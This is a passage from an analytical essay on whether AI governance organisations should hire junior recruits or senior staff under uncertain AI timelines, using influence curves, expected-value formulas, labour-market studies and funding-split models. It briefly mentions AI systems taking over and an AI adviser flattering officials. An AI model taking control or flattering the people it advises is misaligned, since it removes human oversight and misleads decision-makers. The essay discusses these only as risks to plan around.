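If this continues after transformative AI arrives, the recruit's later value holds up well and may rise. At 34 she could be supervising the equivalent of a large research staff. The senior hire also does well, and has an advantage in the first few years because she can already recognise a bad clause. Todd expects many organisations to have fewer junior workers and perhaps slightly more managers in the short term. The recruit would therefore benefit once she was a manager, but might find it harder to become one.

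### AI does nearly all the analysis

In a more extreme case, AI does almost all the policy labour and a few officials make the decisions. Todd's distinction between 99% and 100% automation helps here. He describes an Epoch AI economic model in which AI eventually does every economically important task. Human wages rise tenfold and keep rising for a while after full automation becomes possible, because automation takes time to roll out, but they start to crash several years later. If AI never does more than 99% of tasks, wages in the model keep rising indefinitely and everyone ends up working on the remaining 1%.

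People might keep that 1% because AI can't do it, because they don't allow AI to do it, or because they care that a human does it. It could include overseeing AI systems, telling them what we want, and plausibly governing. Todd doesn't know whether this outcome is more likely than one in which the AI economy produces so much more per unit of energy without humans that people end up with no important work.

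But high average wages wouldn't guarantee work for policy staff. Todd recalls that cash machines roughly halved the number of tellers needed to run a bank branch. Banks then opened so many more branches that the total number of tellers rose for another 20 years, until customers moved to online banking. Cheaper policy analysis won't lead to more House offices in the same way, because the House is fixed at 435 members. Governments may create new posts for people who check AI systems, but most analysts would probably have to do something else.

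Fewer posts wouldn't necessarily reduce the recruit's expected influence. Suppose 50 people shape a government's AI policy before transformative AI and only five do afterwards, each with ten times as much influence. If her chance of getting one of these posts falls from one in ten to one in a hundred, her expected influence is unchanged. The total influence of people who share her aims falls only if they get a smaller share of the posts.

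Whether human staff will still matter depends on whom leaders choose. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that officials choose advisers largely for personal acquaintance, loyalty and shared ideology, even when impartial experts would give better advice. This is a bad habit, but it would help someone who had worked near those officials for years. If transformative AI arrives in 2031, that person is more likely to be today's senior hire than a junior recruit who is then 29. If it arrives in 2038, the junior recruit will have had twelve years to become well known.

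She might also get the post and find that it carries little power. If an AI system sends her 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each. She could refuse any of them, but she wouldn't have time to work out which. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how people might voluntarily hand over one function after another to more competent AI systems until they had little influence left. Competition could push them to do so even if it left them worse off in the end, since a government that checked every decision might fall behind one that didn't.

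### What people can safely leave to AI

Handing decisions over to AI is sometimes reasonable. If AI is aligned and much wiser than we are, it may seem pointless to train a human to solve problems that AI could solve better in 2036. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems, such as drug discovery, where searching by hand today helps only until AI gets much better at it. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that changes people's preferences, because both will probably come late, when better AI can help.

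They make exceptions for problems that arise before AI can solve them, such as AI that damages public reasoning before anyone can use AI to govern it well. They also except late problems that people can influence only early on, so they worry about precedents, slow negotiations and who holds office. Some early work also makes AI's later help more useful. For instance, officials might rely on an AI adviser that flatters them unless someone has already set standards for how such advisers should behave.

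People can sometimes postpone a problem until AI can help. For instance, countries could agree to hold off on sending settlement probes beyond the Solar System while they work out how to share what lies there. Humans would have to negotiate that pause, but they wouldn't have to know the best final rules.

The implications for hiring are mixed. Most of the work that MacAskill and Moorhouse don't want to leave to AI has to happen before superintelligence, which favours people who can do it soonest. After that, a mid-career person's job narrows to deciding what to ask AI for, judging whether to trust the answer, and persuading other people to act on it. An employer who expects that future shouldn't train recruits mainly to write long reports on technologies that don't exist yet.

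### People lose control

The recruit's later value disappears if AI systems take over, or if a small group gains enough power to ignore everyone else. Even a high office may not help her in the second case. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that rulers normally depend on many supporters, but could rely on far fewer if they had a loyal automated army and bureaucracy. Such rulers could replace an official who refused an order with a machine that would carry it out.

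The senior hire would also lose her later influence, but by then she would have used a larger share of her total. Suppose both start in 2026 and neither leaves. The recruit is on the slow, steep curve and reaches ten units of influence after ten years, while the senior hire has ten units throughout. If people keep control for all ten years, the recruit's total influence is 39% of the senior hire's. If they lose control after five years, it is 19%. Losing control at that point removes half of the senior hire's total influence over the decade and about three-quarters of the recruit's.

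This calculation leaves out the chance that either hire helps prevent the loss of control. Including that chance would also favour the senior hire, who has more influence early on, although a junior researcher who finds a better way to detect a power grab could contribute a great deal.

### Whether junior jobs are disappearing

Even if mid-career people keep their influence, the recruit has to reach mid-career, and AI may remove some of the jobs through which people usually get there. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence on this. It uses records from ADP, which handles payroll for many American employers, to follow a fixed set of firms each month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to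 AI.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and employment across all the firms rose by about 6%.

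The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. This is worrying for a 24-year-old looking for a job, but less so for one who already has one.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. When they compare only the most and least exposed groups, employment of young workers differs by about 18 percentage points, but adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees halves this to nine. This could be because something else has hurt graduates, such as disrupted education during the pandemic, or because AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

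Iscenko and Millet (2026) think the AI explanation is flawed. One alternative explanation is interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022, but adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to them leaves the 18 points almost unchanged.

Remote work is a more serious competing explanation for the fall in junior hiring. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Occupations exposed to AI are mostly the same ones that people can do from home. Considered separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. When the analysis included both, remote work still predicted the fall, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

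Remote work might help explain the fall in the junior share of hiring, because managers find it harder to supervise beginners they rarely see, and those beginners learn more slowly. The timing also fits. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the share began to fall in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with the payroll data and found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. They also found slower growth for young workers in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank telling and filing. The two teams used different data and defined "junior" differently, so neither result settles the question. AI can't have started a decline that began before ChatGPT, but it may well have made it worse. The gap has widened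 to 19% from 15% in July 2025, and Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025.

If remote work is the main cause, an AI governance organisation can avoid much of the problem by having recruits work in the same office as their managers. If AI is the main cause, the organisation will have to change the work itself.

Neither study is about policy staff, and the payroll figures represent government poorly. Across education, health and public administration, the payroll figures show employment of young workers growing about 7 points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. A large national survey by the Census Bureau shows it growing about 25 points more. Changes in the survey's weighting account for roughly half of that difference, but the rest still favors the most exposed occupations. In professional, information and financial services, both sources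 show the expected result, with similar gaps of more than 20 points in favor of the least exposed occupations.

The House has fewer permanent entry-level posts than it used to, but AI probably isn't the main reason. Nehls finds in *When Interns Become Infrastructure* that these posts have gradually declined while offices have hired many more interns. The pattern began in 2019, when Congress created a fund to pay interns in every member's office, and flat budgets have recently accelerated it. A recruit who hopes to follow the usual route from staff assistant to legislative director now has fewer places to start.

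### Whether AI helps recruits learn

AI could make a junior hire less useful today and still make her a better investment. Lambert and Schindler have a model of hiring that can show how. They built it to study remote work, but the same reasoning applies to AI. The value of a junior worker to an employer is

*J* = (*c* + *λS*) / (*r* + *λ* + *δ*)

Here *c* is what a junior produces each year minus her salary and the cost of supervising her, *S* is the value of a senior worker, and *λ* is the yearly rate at which juniors become senior. The employer discounts the future at rate *r*, and juniors leave at rate *δ*.

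Suppose *S* is 100, *r* is 5%, *δ* is 10%, and juniors take eight years on average to become senior, so *λ* is 0.125. If a junior's work just covers her costs, *c* is zero and she is worth about 45. If AI takes over some of the work that covered her costs, and *c* falls to −5, she is worth about 27. But if AI also helps her become senior in four years, her value rises to 50. If she instead takes 16 years because she no longer gets enough practice, it falls to about 6. These numbers are invented, but they show that AI's effect on learning could matter more than its effect on her current output.

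AI may help policy recruits learn faster. A recruit can ask a chatbot to explain budget procedure at any hour without bothering a colleague. Todd suggests that AI could let a nurse do some work that used to require a doctor with ten years' experience, because the AI would supply the experience. A policy recruit with similar help could take on harder work sooner.

IBTimes UK's *AI Is Wiping Out Entry-Level Jobs* reports that 68% of more than 9,000 entry-level employees surveyed in 48 countries said AI had made them more productive. But people can produce more without learning more. A recruit who has AI write a briefing in ten minutes may never understand the reasons for any errors in it.

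Juniors have traditionally learned by doing research and writing first drafts for a manager to correct, but AI is now taking over this work, IBTimes UK reports in *The Office Apprenticeship That Built Generations of Experts Is Disappearing*. Two senior engineers at Microsoft say AI multiplies what experienced engineers can do but holds back junior ones, who lack the judgment to direct it or check its output. This roughly fits Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data, in which experienced workers' employment has grown faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and mentoring and can't easily write down.

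A lot of policy knowledge is tacit too. AI could help a recruit learn the published rules faster, but it can do less to help her build the contacts and reputation she also needs. So it seems likely to shorten the early part of her influence curve more than the later part, which should matter most after transformative AI arrives.

Congress also shows that institutions can lose this knowledge even without AI. TaxProf Blog describes an older way of writing tax law, in which members and their staff made the main policy choices and a small group of specialists worked on the text. Drafting now relies less on long experience, a decline that may date back to the weakening of committee chairs in the 1970s. If staff already know less about existing law, they will find it harder to teach recruits to spot mistakes in AI drafts.

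Employers can still preserve some of the practice. IBTimes UK describes a real estate firm that asks junior staff to assess a local market by walking the streets and studying the traffic before they compare their work with an AI version. An AI governance organisation could have the recruit write her own analysis of a bill, compare it with the AI's, and then go through the differences with someone who has negotiated a bill. This would take some of the senior person's time and make the recruit slower in her first year.

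## Calculating the expected value of a junior hire

When an employer asks the recruit to analyse a bill before she sees the AI's version, a senior colleague spends time on her in 2026 so that she will be more capable in the 2030s. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much her later work is worth today. The inequality *a* + *g* ≥ *r* can't settle this, because it only separates recruits who are in time from those who are too late. An expected-value calculation multiplies what she could contribute in each case by the probability of that case and adds the results, so a chance of being in time counts towards her expected value.

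### Ord's discount

The simplest calculation of this kind is the discount Ord applies to a book in his essay for Forethought, which leaves the book 80% of its value:

value = (chance that transformative AI has not arrived) × (value ignoring AI timelines)

The same discount leaves the recruit with about 67% of her value, because under Ord's forecast she has a two in three chance of reaching mid-career first.

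This counts only what a project achieves before arrival. If both were still half as useful afterwards, a book would keep 90% of its value (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) and a recruit about 83%. So if the continuing-decisions reply is right, Ord's discount is too harsh.

In another way it's too lenient, because it gives full credit to a book that has only one year to have an effect before transformative AI arrives. The error is worse for a recruit, whose contribution is spread over a whole career. To avoid both errors, an employer has to look at each year separately.

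### Building the formula

It also helps to ask when decisions will be made, not only when general AI will arrive. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, Todd says the timeline that matters for a career is when a person can have the most impact. He thinks this will probably be just before and just after general AI, but that if progress is slower there could still be a lot to do 10 or 15 years later. The newsletter Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* similarly treats the importance of AI decisions as spread over many years, some of which have probably already passed.

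If there is one decision and everyone knows it will come in year *t* of the recruit's career, her value is her influence in that year, *I*(*t*). If the year is uncertain, the employer multiplies her influence in each possible year by the probability that the decision comes then, and adds up the results. (If there are several decisions, the employer does the same calculation using each decision's share of their total importance instead of a probability.) The probabilities can add up to less than one, because people may lose control before they get to decide.

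Each term also needs a factor *R*(*t*), the chance that the hire is still in the field in year *t*. Another factor, *L*(*t*), is leverage, since the same amount of influence may change more in 2028 than in 2041.

Finally, a decision can stay open for several years. If the window opens in year *y* and lasts *w* years, the employer averages her contribution over that period:

*V* = Σ *p*(*y*) × average of [*I*(*t*) × *L*(*t*) × *R*(*t*)] from *t* = *y* to *t* = *y* + *w*

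Here *p*(*y*) is the probability that the window opens in year *y*, and Σ means the sum over all possible opening years. When *w* is zero, the average is her contribution in year *y*.

The formula leaves out the ordinary work she does before the decision, which might justify part of her salary by itself.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The recruit is on the slow, steep curve, so her influence after *t* years is 10^(*t*/10) until it levels off at 10 in year ten. The senior hire's influence stays at 8, which the recruit overtakes soon after year nine. The decision comes in year 2, 7 or 15 (2028, 2033 or 2041). These dates loosely follow the three scenarios Todd uses for career planning, in which AI research is automated within a few years, in the early 2030s, or only after a long plateau.

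To begin with, the decision is over within the year, nobody leaves the field, and leverage is always 1.

| Decision year | Probability | Junior's influence | Probability × influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 5.01 | 1.75 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 10.00 | 2.50 |

The total is 4.89 before rounding. Just over half of that comes from year 15, the least likely of the three dates. If the decision were certain to come in year 2, which is roughly the assumption behind the argument for senior hires, she would be worth only 1.58.

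The senior hire is worth 8 whenever the decision comes, so the junior is worth 61% as much. She gives more expected influence per dollar if she costs less than 61% of what the senior hire costs. If a senior hire costs $200,000 a year, the junior's break-even cost is about $122,000, including her manager's time supervising her. If only year 2 counted, it would be about $40,000, which probably wouldn't cover her salary in Washington.

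The comparison assumes that the employer pays for both people over the same period. If the employer instead pays for only the first two years and later employers pay for the rest, only the costs of those two years should be compared. But much of the benefit might then go to another organisation. That benefit still counts in full for a funder who cares about the whole field, but not for a think tank that needs its own staff in 2033.

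The next table changes the window length and the attrition rate. With ten-year windows, the decision is equally likely to come at any time in the ten years after each opening date.

| Assumptions | Junior | Senior | Break-even cost ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision in year 2 only | 1.58 | 8.00 | 0.20 |
| Year 2, 7 or 15 | 4.89 | 8.00 | 0.61 |
| Ten-year windows from those dates | 7.97 | 8.00 | 1.00 |
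| Year 2, 7 or 15, with 8% yearly attrition | 2.23 | 4.84 | 0.46 |
| Ten-year windows, with 8% yearly attrition | 2.80 | 3.29 | 0.85 |

With ten-year windows and no attrition, the two are worth almost exactly the same. Her average influence is 5.65 over the window opening in year 2, 9.17 over the one opening in year 7, and 10 over the last window.

Attrition reduces the junior hire's expected value more than the senior's, even when both leave at the same rate, because more of the junior's value comes in later years. At 8% a year, each has an 85% chance of still being in the field in year 2, but only a 29% chance in year 15. If the junior leaves at that rate and the senior never does, the ratio falls to 0.28. If both leave at 19% a year, a pessimistic rate based on congressional figures, the ratio is 0.33. Employers can reduce attrition, and keeping a good recruit could be worth as much as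 finding one.

Two other assumptions matter. Giving the senior hire 10 units of influence instead of 8 lowers the original ratio from 0.61 to 0.49. If there is instead a 50% chance that people will no longer be able to make the decision in year 15, the junior is worth 3.64 and the senior 7. The ratio is then 0.52, less than a sixth below the original.

### Why uncertainty alone doesn't help her

The recruit's value rises from 1.58 in the year-2 case to 4.89 because the other two possible dates are later. The three dates average out at year 7, and she would be worth 5.01 if the employer knew the decision would come in exactly that year, so uncertainty around year 7 slightly lowers her value.

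Whether uncertainty helps her depends on the shape of her influence curve. Jensen's inequality covers the two simple cases. If the curve keeps getting steeper (convex), the average of its values at several dates is at least as high as its value at the average date. If the curve keeps flattening (concave), the average of its values is no higher than its value at the average date.

Her influence grows faster each year for ten years and then stays flat, so uncertainty about when the decision will come can raise or lower her expected influence. Suppose the decision is equally likely to come in year 2 or year 8. Her average influence is 3.95, compared with 3.16 if it is certain to come in year 5, because she gains more from three extra years than she loses from three fewer. Now suppose the decision is equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15. Her average is 6.58, compared with 10 if it is certain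 to come in year 10, because five extra years add nothing after her influence has peaked, while five fewer reduce it by more than two-thirds.

The cap makes a big difference. If her influence kept growing at the same rate, it would reach 31.6 by year 15, and she would be worth 10.29 over the original three dates, about twice her value at year 7. But few people's influence triples between their tenth and fifteenth years of work, and if an employer extends the curve that far, the result will depend mostly on that assumption.

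A steeper curve has a similar effect even with a cap. If she became 100 times as influential in ten years and then stopped gaining influence, she would be worth 34.8 over the three dates and 25.1 at year 7, so uncertainty would raise her value by nearly 40%. The steeper curve doesn't make her a better hire than before, though, because it also puts senior people further ahead of beginners. A senior hire with 80 units would be worth more than twice as much as she is.

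On the fast, flat curve, where she becomes an expert in a niche within a year, uncertainty about the date lowers her expected value slightly, from 9.33 at year 7 to 9.06 over the three dates. But she already has 8.2 units in year 2, slightly more than the senior hire in this example, so an employer who expects her to follow that curve needn't worry much about when decisions will be made.

A broad forecast doesn't by itself justify hiring junior people. Ord's distribution raises the expected value of a junior hire because half of it lies after 2038. Another forecaster could be just as unsure whether the decision will come in 2027 or 2031, but that uncertainty would add very little to the hire's expected value.

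Long windows also raise her value mainly by making decisions later. A ten-year window makes the average decision five years later, in year 12 rather than year 7. If each decision took place within a single year but came five years later than in the original example, she would be worth 8.00, almost the same as the 7.97 with long windows. Her value also depends on how decisions are spread across the window. If choices made when the window opens carried half of the importance, because they set the terms for the rest, she would be worth about 6.4.

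### Extra weight for early decisions

Assuming constant leverage probably overstates the recruit's value. Multiplier gives two arguments from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt for giving early decisions more weight. If the decisive years come soon, few people will have prepared for them, whereas in later scenarios world leaders and many others will probably have started working on the problem. People who prepare for early scenarios can also target their work better, because they have a good idea of which companies, countries and politicians will matter. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, adds that someone who plans for early arrival can usually change plans if AI takes longer, while someone who plans for late arrival may not have time to change if it comes early.

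Multiplier's example is a master's degree in public policy that takes all of 2027 and 2028 and makes a person 40% more effective from 2029 through 2036. Greenblatt roughly endorsed putting 15% of the importance of AI decisions before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. The student misses the first 15% but gets 1.4 times as much from the next 45%, for a score of 0.63. Someone who goes straight to work scores 0.60, so the degree is narrowly worth taking. Both scores leave out the years after 2036, when the degree makes no difference.

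Then Multiplier triples the weight on decisions before 2029 and divides the weight on those after 2036 by three. The four shares, rescaled to add up to 100%, become about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. The student now scores 0.61 and the person who skipped the degree scores 0.87, so the advice changes even though the forecasts are the same.

The worked example is just as sensitive to these weights. With three times the leverage in 2028 and a third of it in 2041, the junior is worth 4.49 and the senior 13.07, so the break-even ratio falls from 0.61 to 0.34. The junior's value hardly changes, but the senior's rises by more than 60% because she has full influence in the year that now counts most.

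The recruit is worth more under Greenblatt's later dates. If she has two, five and nine years' experience in his first three periods and has reached the limit by the last, her break-even ratio is 0.83 without the leverage weights and 0.54 with them. So even someone who thinks early work has much more leverage could reasonably pay her half a senior salary.

The weights come from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and Multiplier concedes that they may be totally wrong. Tripling the weight on early decisions is a large adjustment to base on that survey, although leaving the weights equal would also be a guess.

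Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, questions whether early scenarios deserve any extra weight. It compares worlds in which AI companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better, so the note estimates how good that future would be in each world. Taylor's estimate is about 1.3 times as high for 2035 as for 2027, and MacAskill's is about 1.5 times as high. Both think very early automation makes it more likely that a few people seize power, while very late automation gives authoritarian countries more influence.

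On these figures, reducing the risk of takeover by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 world would do as much good as reducing it by one point in the 2035 world. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well be able to reduce the risk by that much more in the 2027 world. This is harder for the recruit because, on the steep curve, she is 6.3 times as influential in 2035 as in 2027. Each unit of her influence would have to reduce the risk about eight to ten times as much in the 2027 world to do the same good.

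Taylor and MacAskill warn that they might have reached a different ranking with a slightly different model, or even on a different day. The estimates are too fragile to support a conclusion that depends on a factor of 1.3. The estimates are still useful because they show that a senior hire and a junior hire can agree about everything else and still be right to plan for different dates, because their abilities differ.

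The type of work matters too. For people who want to improve the future in worlds without a takeover, Forethought tentatively favours later scenarios, because a takeover is less likely in them. A recruit who wants to work on the rights of digital minds may therefore have more reason to plan for the 2040s than one who wants to help prevent a takeover.

Two employers who care only about survival could still weight the years in opposite directions if they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Delaney points out that if the risk is generally low, most of it probably lies in scenarios where AI arrives unusually early, so those are the ones to work on. If the risk is very high, humanity may have a good chance of surviving only when AI arrives late, and it could make sense to focus on those scenarios instead.

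### Growing influence and falling leverage

In his interview for 80,000 Hours, Todd responds to the case for focusing on early scenarios by saying that a young person's ability to help grows while leverage falls. He therefore thinks the average person should plan for a scenario a little later than the earliest. Established people, who have less to gain from more preparation, can concentrate on the earliest.

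He says the best year for someone's impact is "where those two cross". This isn't quite right, because the point where the curves cross depends on the units. Suppose the recruit's influence grows from 1 to 10 over ten years and leverage falls by 10% a year. If leverage starts at 10, the curves cross around year 7. If the employer measures the same leverage on a scale that starts at 5, they cross around year 5, even though the best year hasn't changed.

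Her impact in a given year is influence multiplied by leverage, so the best year is the one in which that product is highest. The product keeps rising as long as her influence grows by a larger percentage than leverage falls. It peaks when the two rates are equal:

*I*′(*t*) / *I*(*t*) = −*L*′(*t*) / *L*(*t*)

The left side is the percentage growth rate of her influence, and the right side is the percentage rate at which leverage declines. These are continuous rates, so they differ slightly from yearly changes. In the example with 10% decline, her influence grows faster than leverage falls until year 10, when her influence stops growing, so year 10 is best on either scale.

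Most people's growth slows more gradually. Suppose her influence is growing at 40% a year when she starts and the rate drops by four percentage points each year. If leverage falls at 10% a year, she will be best placed to help about halfway through year 8. If it falls at 20% a year, she will be best placed in year 5. If it falls at more than 40% a year, she will be best placed on her first day.

With Multiplier's weights, influence times leverage for the recruit is 4.8 in 2028, 5.0 in 2033 and 3.3 in 2041. For the senior hire, it is 24, 8 and 2.7. This fits Todd's advice well, since the senior hire should clearly aim for 2028 and the recruit has a slight reason to aim for 2033. But these figures assume that a decision comes in the given year. To choose a target, each hire should also multiply by the probability of a decision that year. With the example's probabilities of 40% for 2028 and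 35% for 2033, the result narrowly favours 2028 for the recruit.

Delaney suggests planning for the 30th percentile of one's distribution, the date by which there is a 30% chance of arrival. On Ord's forecast this is around 2033, when the recruit would have about five units of influence. On Kokotajlo's forecast from March it is around 2029, when she would have two. Delaney calls this rule very simplistic, and thinks school pupils should plan for a later date and people in key government posts for an earlier one, even when they agree on the forecast.

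Nobody has measured how fast leverage in AI governance is falling, but the growth of the field gives a rough idea. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and funds much of this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If each doubling of total effort does the same amount of good, the effect of one extra unit of effort is inversely proportional to the total. On that assumption, with 10% growth the recruit's influence times leverage rises from 1 when she starts to 3.9 in year ten. With 25% growth, it rises only to 1.07, because falling leverage would offset nearly all the influence she gains from promotions.

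Forethought treats this growth as a reason to favour later scenarios, since a larger community can do more. That reasoning holds for the community as a whole but not necessarily for a single hire, who becomes a smaller part of it each year.

Todd also makes a stronger claim for preparation in a forum comment. He suggests that people can gain about ten times as much leverage (here he means something closer to influence) by building up their careers, organisations or movements, and that this can easily make up for the risk of being too late. A tenfold gain is worth waiting for if there is more than a 10% chance of using it. But under Multiplier's weights, leverage falls ninefold between 2028 and 2041, which would cancel nearly all of the gain if it took until 2041 to arrive.

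Falling leverage makes shorter training less attractive too. Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that someone who spends a year becoming 20% more productive makes up for the lost year in roughly four or five years. With constant leverage, making up the year takes five years of work after the training, so someone with only five years in total would lose slightly by training. If leverage falls by 10% a year, it takes nearly eight. An employer deciding whether to send the recruit on a year-long course should look for a bigger improvement than 20%, or a shorter course.

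### How likely an early decision has to be

Some employers may find it easier to judge one probability than to fill in the whole formula. *Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world* takes this approach for a first-year university student who can either rush into AI safety research or study first. Rushing produces 5 units of impact if AI transforms the world soon and 2 if it takes longer, while studying produces 0 and 50. If the two cases are equally likely, studying has an expected impact of 25 units and rushing 3.5. Rushing is the better choice only if the chance of early transformation is above about 91%.

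Nearly all of that confidence comes from the invented figure of 50 units for studying in the slower world. If the figure were 5, the threshold would fall to about 38%, and the advice would reverse for anyone who thinks the odds are even.

The same test works for the recruit. Suppose she costs half as much as the senior hire, and any probability that doesn't go to year 2 is split between years 7 and 15 in the same proportions as before. She gives more expected influence per dollar as long as the chance of a year-2 decision is below these levels:

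| Assumptions | Highest chance of a year-2 decision |
| --- | --- |
| Constant leverage, no attrition | 56% |
| Constant leverage, 8% yearly attrition | 34% |
| Multiplier's leverage weights, no attrition | 16% |
| Multiplier's leverage weights, 8% yearly attrition | 8% |

To prefer the recruit, an employer who accepts both adjustments would need to be more than 90% sure that the decision won't come in 2028. Few employers could honestly claim that after this year's forecasts. So the recruit can lose the comparison even if early decisions are unlikely, as long as each one is over within a year.

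Ten-year windows give a very different result. Suppose the first window is certain to open in 2028 but the decision is equally likely to come at any time until 2038. With 8% attrition and Multiplier's weights applied to each calendar year, the recruit is worth 51% as much as the senior hire. She costs half as much, so she is very slightly better value, even though she will have worked for only two years when the window opens. An employer who expects an emergency law in 2028 should want the senior hire, while one who expects a treaty negotiation to begin that year and last a decade could sensibly choose either.

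## Dividing resources among senior hires, junior training and later recruitment

An employer with one salary has to pick one person, even when the candidates' estimated values are almost equal, but a funder with 50 salaries can fund both senior and junior hires. It can also hold money back to recruit experienced people from other fields when an important decision gets close. To divide its money well among these three options, the funder needs to know how much each extra hire would add to what the people it already supports can do.

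### Why a mix can beat the better option

If the tenth senior hire added as much influence as the first, and the same were true of junior hires, the funder should spend everything on whichever kind gives more expected influence per dollar. Uncertainty about when decisions will be made wouldn't change this, because the expected values already include it.

The case for a mix depends on diminishing returns, meaning each extra hire of one kind usually adds less than the one before. The first former committee staffer at a think tank takes the most urgent job, while the fifth may end up following a bill that four colleagues already follow. Later junior recruits are often weaker applicants, and they share the same few managers.

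Suppose a funder has five grants, and each pays for one senior hire or two juniors. The values in the table are invented.

| Spent on | 1st grant | 2nd grant | 3rd grant | 4th grant | 5th grant | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senior hires | 10 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 28 |
| Juniors | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 24 |

Senior hires are worth more on average, at 5.6 per grant against 4.8 for junior hires. But three senior grants and two junior ones are worth 38, ten more than five senior grants. The funder can't improve on this, because a third junior grant would add 4 but replace a senior grant worth 5.

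Diminishing returns also justify hedging, which here means spending something on a case you think less likely or less important so as not to be unprepared for it. Let *p* be the chance that the decisive choices come early, and let *k* be how much more good a given effort does in the early case than in the late one. Suppose each doubling of effort on a case adds the same amount of good, and that preparation for one case is useless in the other. The best share of the budget for the early case is then

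*pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*)

If there is a 40% chance that decisions are made early, and leverage is the same early or late, the early case should get 40% of the money. If leverage is three times as high early on, the early case should get 67%. With Multiplier's ninefold difference, it should get 86%, leaving 14% for the late case. So weights that make one senior hire look far better than one junior hire needn't mean closing the junior pipeline.

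This result depends heavily on the doubling assumption, which makes the first dollar spent on a neglected case extremely valuable. The formula therefore always allocates some money to every case. If the good done rises with the square root of effort instead, the late case gets only about 3% of the money when leverage differs ninefold.

These shares are for the whole field, and individual funders don't have to match them. If the ideal split were even and 70 of the field's 100 people were already preparing for early choices, a funder adding ten people should have all ten prepare for late ones. A think tank that hires only veterans and a fellowship that takes only graduates could both be acting sensibly.

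### Which case the field neglects

The funder therefore needs to know what everyone else is doing, and people disagree about that. In his Forethought essay, Ord says the wider world prepares too little for early arrival, but that people already working on AI risk hedge strongly against it and may even be betting on it. He thinks they probably underrate projects that take five or more years to produce results. His main evidence is the many pleas for work aimed at early arrival, but he isn't sure, because the full portfolio of work is hard to see.

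However, pleas can differ from spending, and the sums that Bergal's team gives to bring in new people don't suggest that the field has given up on them. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord recommends that people specialise in different dates, so that they don't all bet on the same one.

In a LessWrong comment on the Forethought essay, Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks most people should focus on the case where AI arrives early. He gives roughly a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He also expects work aimed at early arrival to stay useful if AI comes late, and thinks the reverse is less true. Senior hires fit this pattern, since someone who helps write an audit law in 2027 can help amend it in 2033, while a student halfway through a long course can't do much about the 2027 law.

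Another commenter, on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the Forethought essay, argues that the field is not well hedged against early arrival, because people research problems other than alignment without asking how anyone would solve them if AI came soon. If so, a think tank could employ ten veterans and still produce work that is useful only if AI arrives late, because its proposals would need a decade of ordinary politics. The funder should classify a project by when it could affect a decision, regardless of the age of the people doing it.

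MacAskill and Taylor add, in a research note for Forethought, that if AI companies automate AI research by the end of 2027, a shortage of capable people will probably limit progress more than a shortage of money, because there will be little time to start projects or train anyone. They suggest that funders, unlike people who can start useful work immediately, should aim at somewhat later scenarios. This is an argument for hiring every senior person who would be good at the job, and then funding juniors before mediocre veterans.

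### Recruiting experienced people later

A funder could also leave the money in the bank until 2034 and then hire a trade negotiator or a former regulator who has never worked on AI. By then the funder will know which decisions are open.

If later recruitment works, a junior pipeline adds less. On the slow, steep curve, the recruit has 6.3 units of influence in 2034. Suppose there is only one post to fill and a 50% chance that an outsider with eight units would be available in time. The recruit then makes a difference only if the outsider isn't available, so training her is worth about 3.15 units. If there are more posts than suitable outsiders, training her is worth the full 6.3 units.

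The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* is the best evidence on how fast governments can bring in outsiders. It examines how the US government could mobilise technical experts in an AI-related national security crisis, and gives these typical delays, some of which can run at the same time.

| Step | Usual time |
| --- | --- |
| Hiring through an expedited route | 3 to 6 months |
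| Secret clearance | Several months |
| Top Secret clearance with access to specially restricted intelligence | At least 6 months, often a year or more |
| Moving a clearance to another agency | Weeks or months |
| Setting up equipment and access to computer systems | A few weeks |

Each route also has legal limits. Universities and nonprofits can lend staff to an agency under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, but AI companies can't, because the act excludes for-profit firms. An agency can hire a company's engineer as an expert or consultant, but not to do the work of its regular employees. The engineer may also own shares in her company, which creates a conflict of interest, and few people would sell their shares for a few weeks of public service. In a crisis, her company might not want to release her, and several agencies could be competing for her.

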